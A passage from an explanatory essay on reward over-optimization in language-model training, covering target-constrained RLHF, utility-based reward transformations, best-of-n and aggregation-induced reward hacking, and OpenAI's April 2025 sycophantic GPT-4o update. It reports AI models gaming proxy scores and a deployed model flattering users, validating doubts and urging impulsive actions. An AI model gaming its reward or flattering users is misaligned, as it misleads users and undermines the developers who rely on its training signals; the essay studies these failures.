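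The researchers were studying scores that stop being useful past some point, not preferences with a peak. Users never wanted replies to match a stranger's wording for its own sake. The researchers also chose the evaluation so that both scores would eventually stop helping, and they say it isn't meant to model human preferences. The experiment therefore shows how to find turning points and train towards them, but not where real users' ratings would start to fall.

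### Holding the scores there

To hold the scores at their targets, Moskovitz and colleagues let the weights change during training. In their most successful version, the model tries to stay close to the original model while each score's average, $v_i$, equals its target, $\theta_i$:

$$\max_\pi \; -\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad v_i = \theta_i \text{ for every } i$$

Each score has a weight, called a Lagrange multiplier. While the score is below its target, its weight goes up, so the score counts for more in training. Once the score passes the target, the weight goes down and can become negative, in which case a higher score lowers the reward. The method therefore doesn't assume that a higher score is always better.

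They compared this version with three others, which treat the target differently:

| Treatment of the target | Effect on a score above the target | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the target | Training pushes it down | Best, by a small margin |
| At least the target | Training stops pushing it up | Close second |
| At most the target, while maximizing a weighted sum | Training pushes it down | Worse, with unstable training |
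| Squared distance from the target as a penalty | Training pushes it down | Worse than the best two |

The "at least" version treats each score as a saturating objective, which removes the incentive to raise a score past its target. The score can still rise as a side effect of training on something else. In this version the intent score drifted past its target, and the researchers think this may be why the evaluation was slightly lower at the end.

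The squared distance may have done badly because it applies to each line of conversation, while the target describes an average. The intent score for a single line is either 0 or 1. With a target of 0.48, the paper's formula penalizes a line that matches the intended purpose by about 0.27 and one that doesn't by about 0.23, so the model does slightly better by getting the intent wrong. As with blood sugar, it matters whether the designer applies the target before or after averaging.

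The level of the targets also mattered. With targets 10% lower, the evaluation improved faster at first but levelled off sooner. With targets 10% higher, training pushed the scores past the point where they were useful. When the researchers trained for three times as long, the version with exact targets was more stable than ordinary training with fixed weights tuned for a shorter run.

They also tried to find the targets during a single run, by repeatedly testing a few sets of targets and moving away from the worst. This took much less computation than the separate runs and still gave good results. The method also beat ordinary training when they added a third score, BLEU, which measures overlap with the person's words. However, BLEU was also one of the six measures in their evaluation, so unless they removed it, they were partly evaluating the chatbot on a score they had trained it to raise.

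All these methods need some access to the true goal. With real users, developers would have to stop from time to time and collect new ratings.

### Later methods

Developers can also stop training when ratings begin to fall, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* lists this early stopping among the current remedies. The drawback with several scores is that one may have passed its useful level while another is still far below its own.

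*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) tests the constrained method with a learned reward model instead of Moskovitz and colleagues' rule-based scores. It finds the turning point by plotting a gold model's judgements over the course of training. The test uses only one reward model, so it can't show how the turning points of several scores depend on one another.

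A score can also go too high without more training. In best-of-$n$ sampling, a chatbot writes $n$ answers and the user sees the one with the highest proxy score. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that as $n$ grows, the proxy score keeps rising, while the true reward rises and then collapses. The paper's method, HedgeTune, calculates how strongly to select for the proxy score, but it needs the true reward for a sample of answers.

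Other recent work on constraints sets minimums, not maximums. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) maximizes some objectives and requires the rest to reach minimum levels. Agnihotri (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, maximizes one objective while keeping the others above adjustable thresholds. A minimum for harmlessness prevents a chatbot from becoming more helpful by becoming dangerous. But a minimum is compatible with the assumption that more is better, and it wouldn't stop a chatbot from becoming too cautious.

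Fixed weights can cause problems even when every score is sound and people always want more of each one. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that training on a fixed weighted sum can favour whichever scores are easiest to raise, because very different combinations of scores can have the same total. Changing the weights during training may help, but setting a target for each score would be the wrong remedy if people want more of all of them.

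### Making high scores count for less

Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, still add the scores up, but they transform them first. They start from the Inada conditions, which economists use to describe how people value a good such as bread:

$$u'(x) > 0, \qquad u''(x) < 0, \qquad \lim_{x\to\infty} u'(x) = 0, \qquad \lim_{x\to 0} u'(x) = \infty$$

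More bread is always better, but the benefit of a little more shrinks from enormous when someone is starving to almost nothing when they already have a huge amount.

Their transformation of a score $r$ is

$$\mathrm{IRT}(r) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{(r-\tau+1)^{1-\gamma}-1}{1-\gamma}, & r > \tau, \\[2mm] \beta\,(r-\tau), & r \le \tau, \end{cases}$$

and when $\gamma = 1$, the first line becomes $\ln(r-\tau+1)$. Here $\tau$ is the lowest acceptable score, $\beta$ sets the penalty for falling below it, and $\gamma$ determines how quickly the curve flattens above it. They got the best results with $\tau = 0$, $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$. The table compares the transformed score with a falling utility that peaks at an invented target of 3.

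| Original score | −3 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformed score | −6 | −2 | 0 | 0.69 | 1.39 | 2.30 |
| Minus the distance from 3 | −6 | −4 | −3 | −2 | 0 | −6 |

Above the threshold, the transformed score meets the first three Inada conditions. It doesn't meet the fourth, because its slope below the threshold is 2, not infinite.

The steeper slope makes it harder for a high score to compensate for a very low one. In one of the researchers' examples, a prisoner asks about common ways to escape from jail. One answer recommends destroying the building, and another mentions breaking a window but warns that this could cause harm. Suppose the first answer scores 5 for helpfulness and −4 for harmlessness, and the second scores 1 and 0. Both plain sums are 1. Transforming the harmlessness scores changes the totals to −3 and 1, so the second answer ranks higher.

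But the transformed score still rises whenever the original does. Going from 3 to 9 adds 0.92 instead of 6, so if people want a caution level of 3, the chatbot still gains by exceeding it, only less. As with the firewood robot, the overshoot stops only if something counts against going further, which here means the KL penalty and any loss of helpfulness.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the transformation by training Gemma 2B, a small Google model, on scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. They transformed only the harmlessness score and compared the result with a model trained on the plain sum of the two scores. A larger Gemma model judged the answers.

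They write that the judge preferred the new model 75% of the time for harmlessness, but this figure leaves out ties. By their formulas, the new model won about 33% of the comparisons, lost 11% and tied 56%. For helpfulness the two models were almost even, with the judge preferring the new one 52% of the time. Maura-Rivero and colleagues presented the same results at a workshop in 2026.

Flattening the high scores contributed little. Without it, the chatbot was slightly less harmless and slightly more helpful. The extra penalty for low scores mattered more, because without it the chatbot often dodged questions and became much less helpful. This penalty also doubles the weight of harmlessness for any answer that scores below zero, whereas the plain sum keeps that weight at 1. Some of the improvement may therefore come from giving harmlessness more weight. Testing a plain sum with a harmlessness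 weight of 2 would help to show whether it does.

### The over-agreeable GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, and the new version was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update reached all users on 25 April. Two days later OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on 28 April it began to restore the previous version.

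OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow its published guidelines, and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed the use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

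OpenAI doesn't give the weights, but invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 5 on the main signal and 3 on users' ratings, and a flattering one scores 3 and 6. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the honest answer wins by 4.4 to 3.9. With equal weights, the flattering answer wins by 4.5 to 4. This can happen even if neither signal has a peak or becomes less accurate.

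OpenAI's account does give some support to the idea that a score stopped tracking what it stood for. In it, the company says that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers, and in its first statement on the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it admits that it focused too much on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up shows that a user liked an answer at the time, but the answer may not have helped her. Kirk and colleagues similarly found that early ratings overstate long-term approval, although they studied warmth, not agreement.

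The account gives much less support to the idea that users' liking for agreement has a peak. OpenAI compared an old version with a new one, not a series of versions with increasing amounts of agreement. In tests before the launch, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Their liking may have peaked beyond the new version's level of agreement, declined over time, or never peaked. The update also changed several things at once, and OpenAI doesn't report retraining the model with only one of those changes.

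Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but the company launched it because the other results looked good. Its launch process did not then include a test for sycophancy. OpenAI has since promised to add one, to let behaviour problems block a launch even when user tests go well, and to let volunteers try some models earlier.

It also said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction, which is meant to be a better proxy, and offer users more control over how ChatGPT behaves. More control would help if people differ in how much agreement or warmth they like, just as an adjustable glucose target helps people with different needs.

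Designers of a sycophancy test can safely assume that less sycophancy is better, provided that they define it as agreeing with users who are wrong. That assumption would fail for a score that penalised all agreement, because the chatbot could raise the score by contradicting users who are right.
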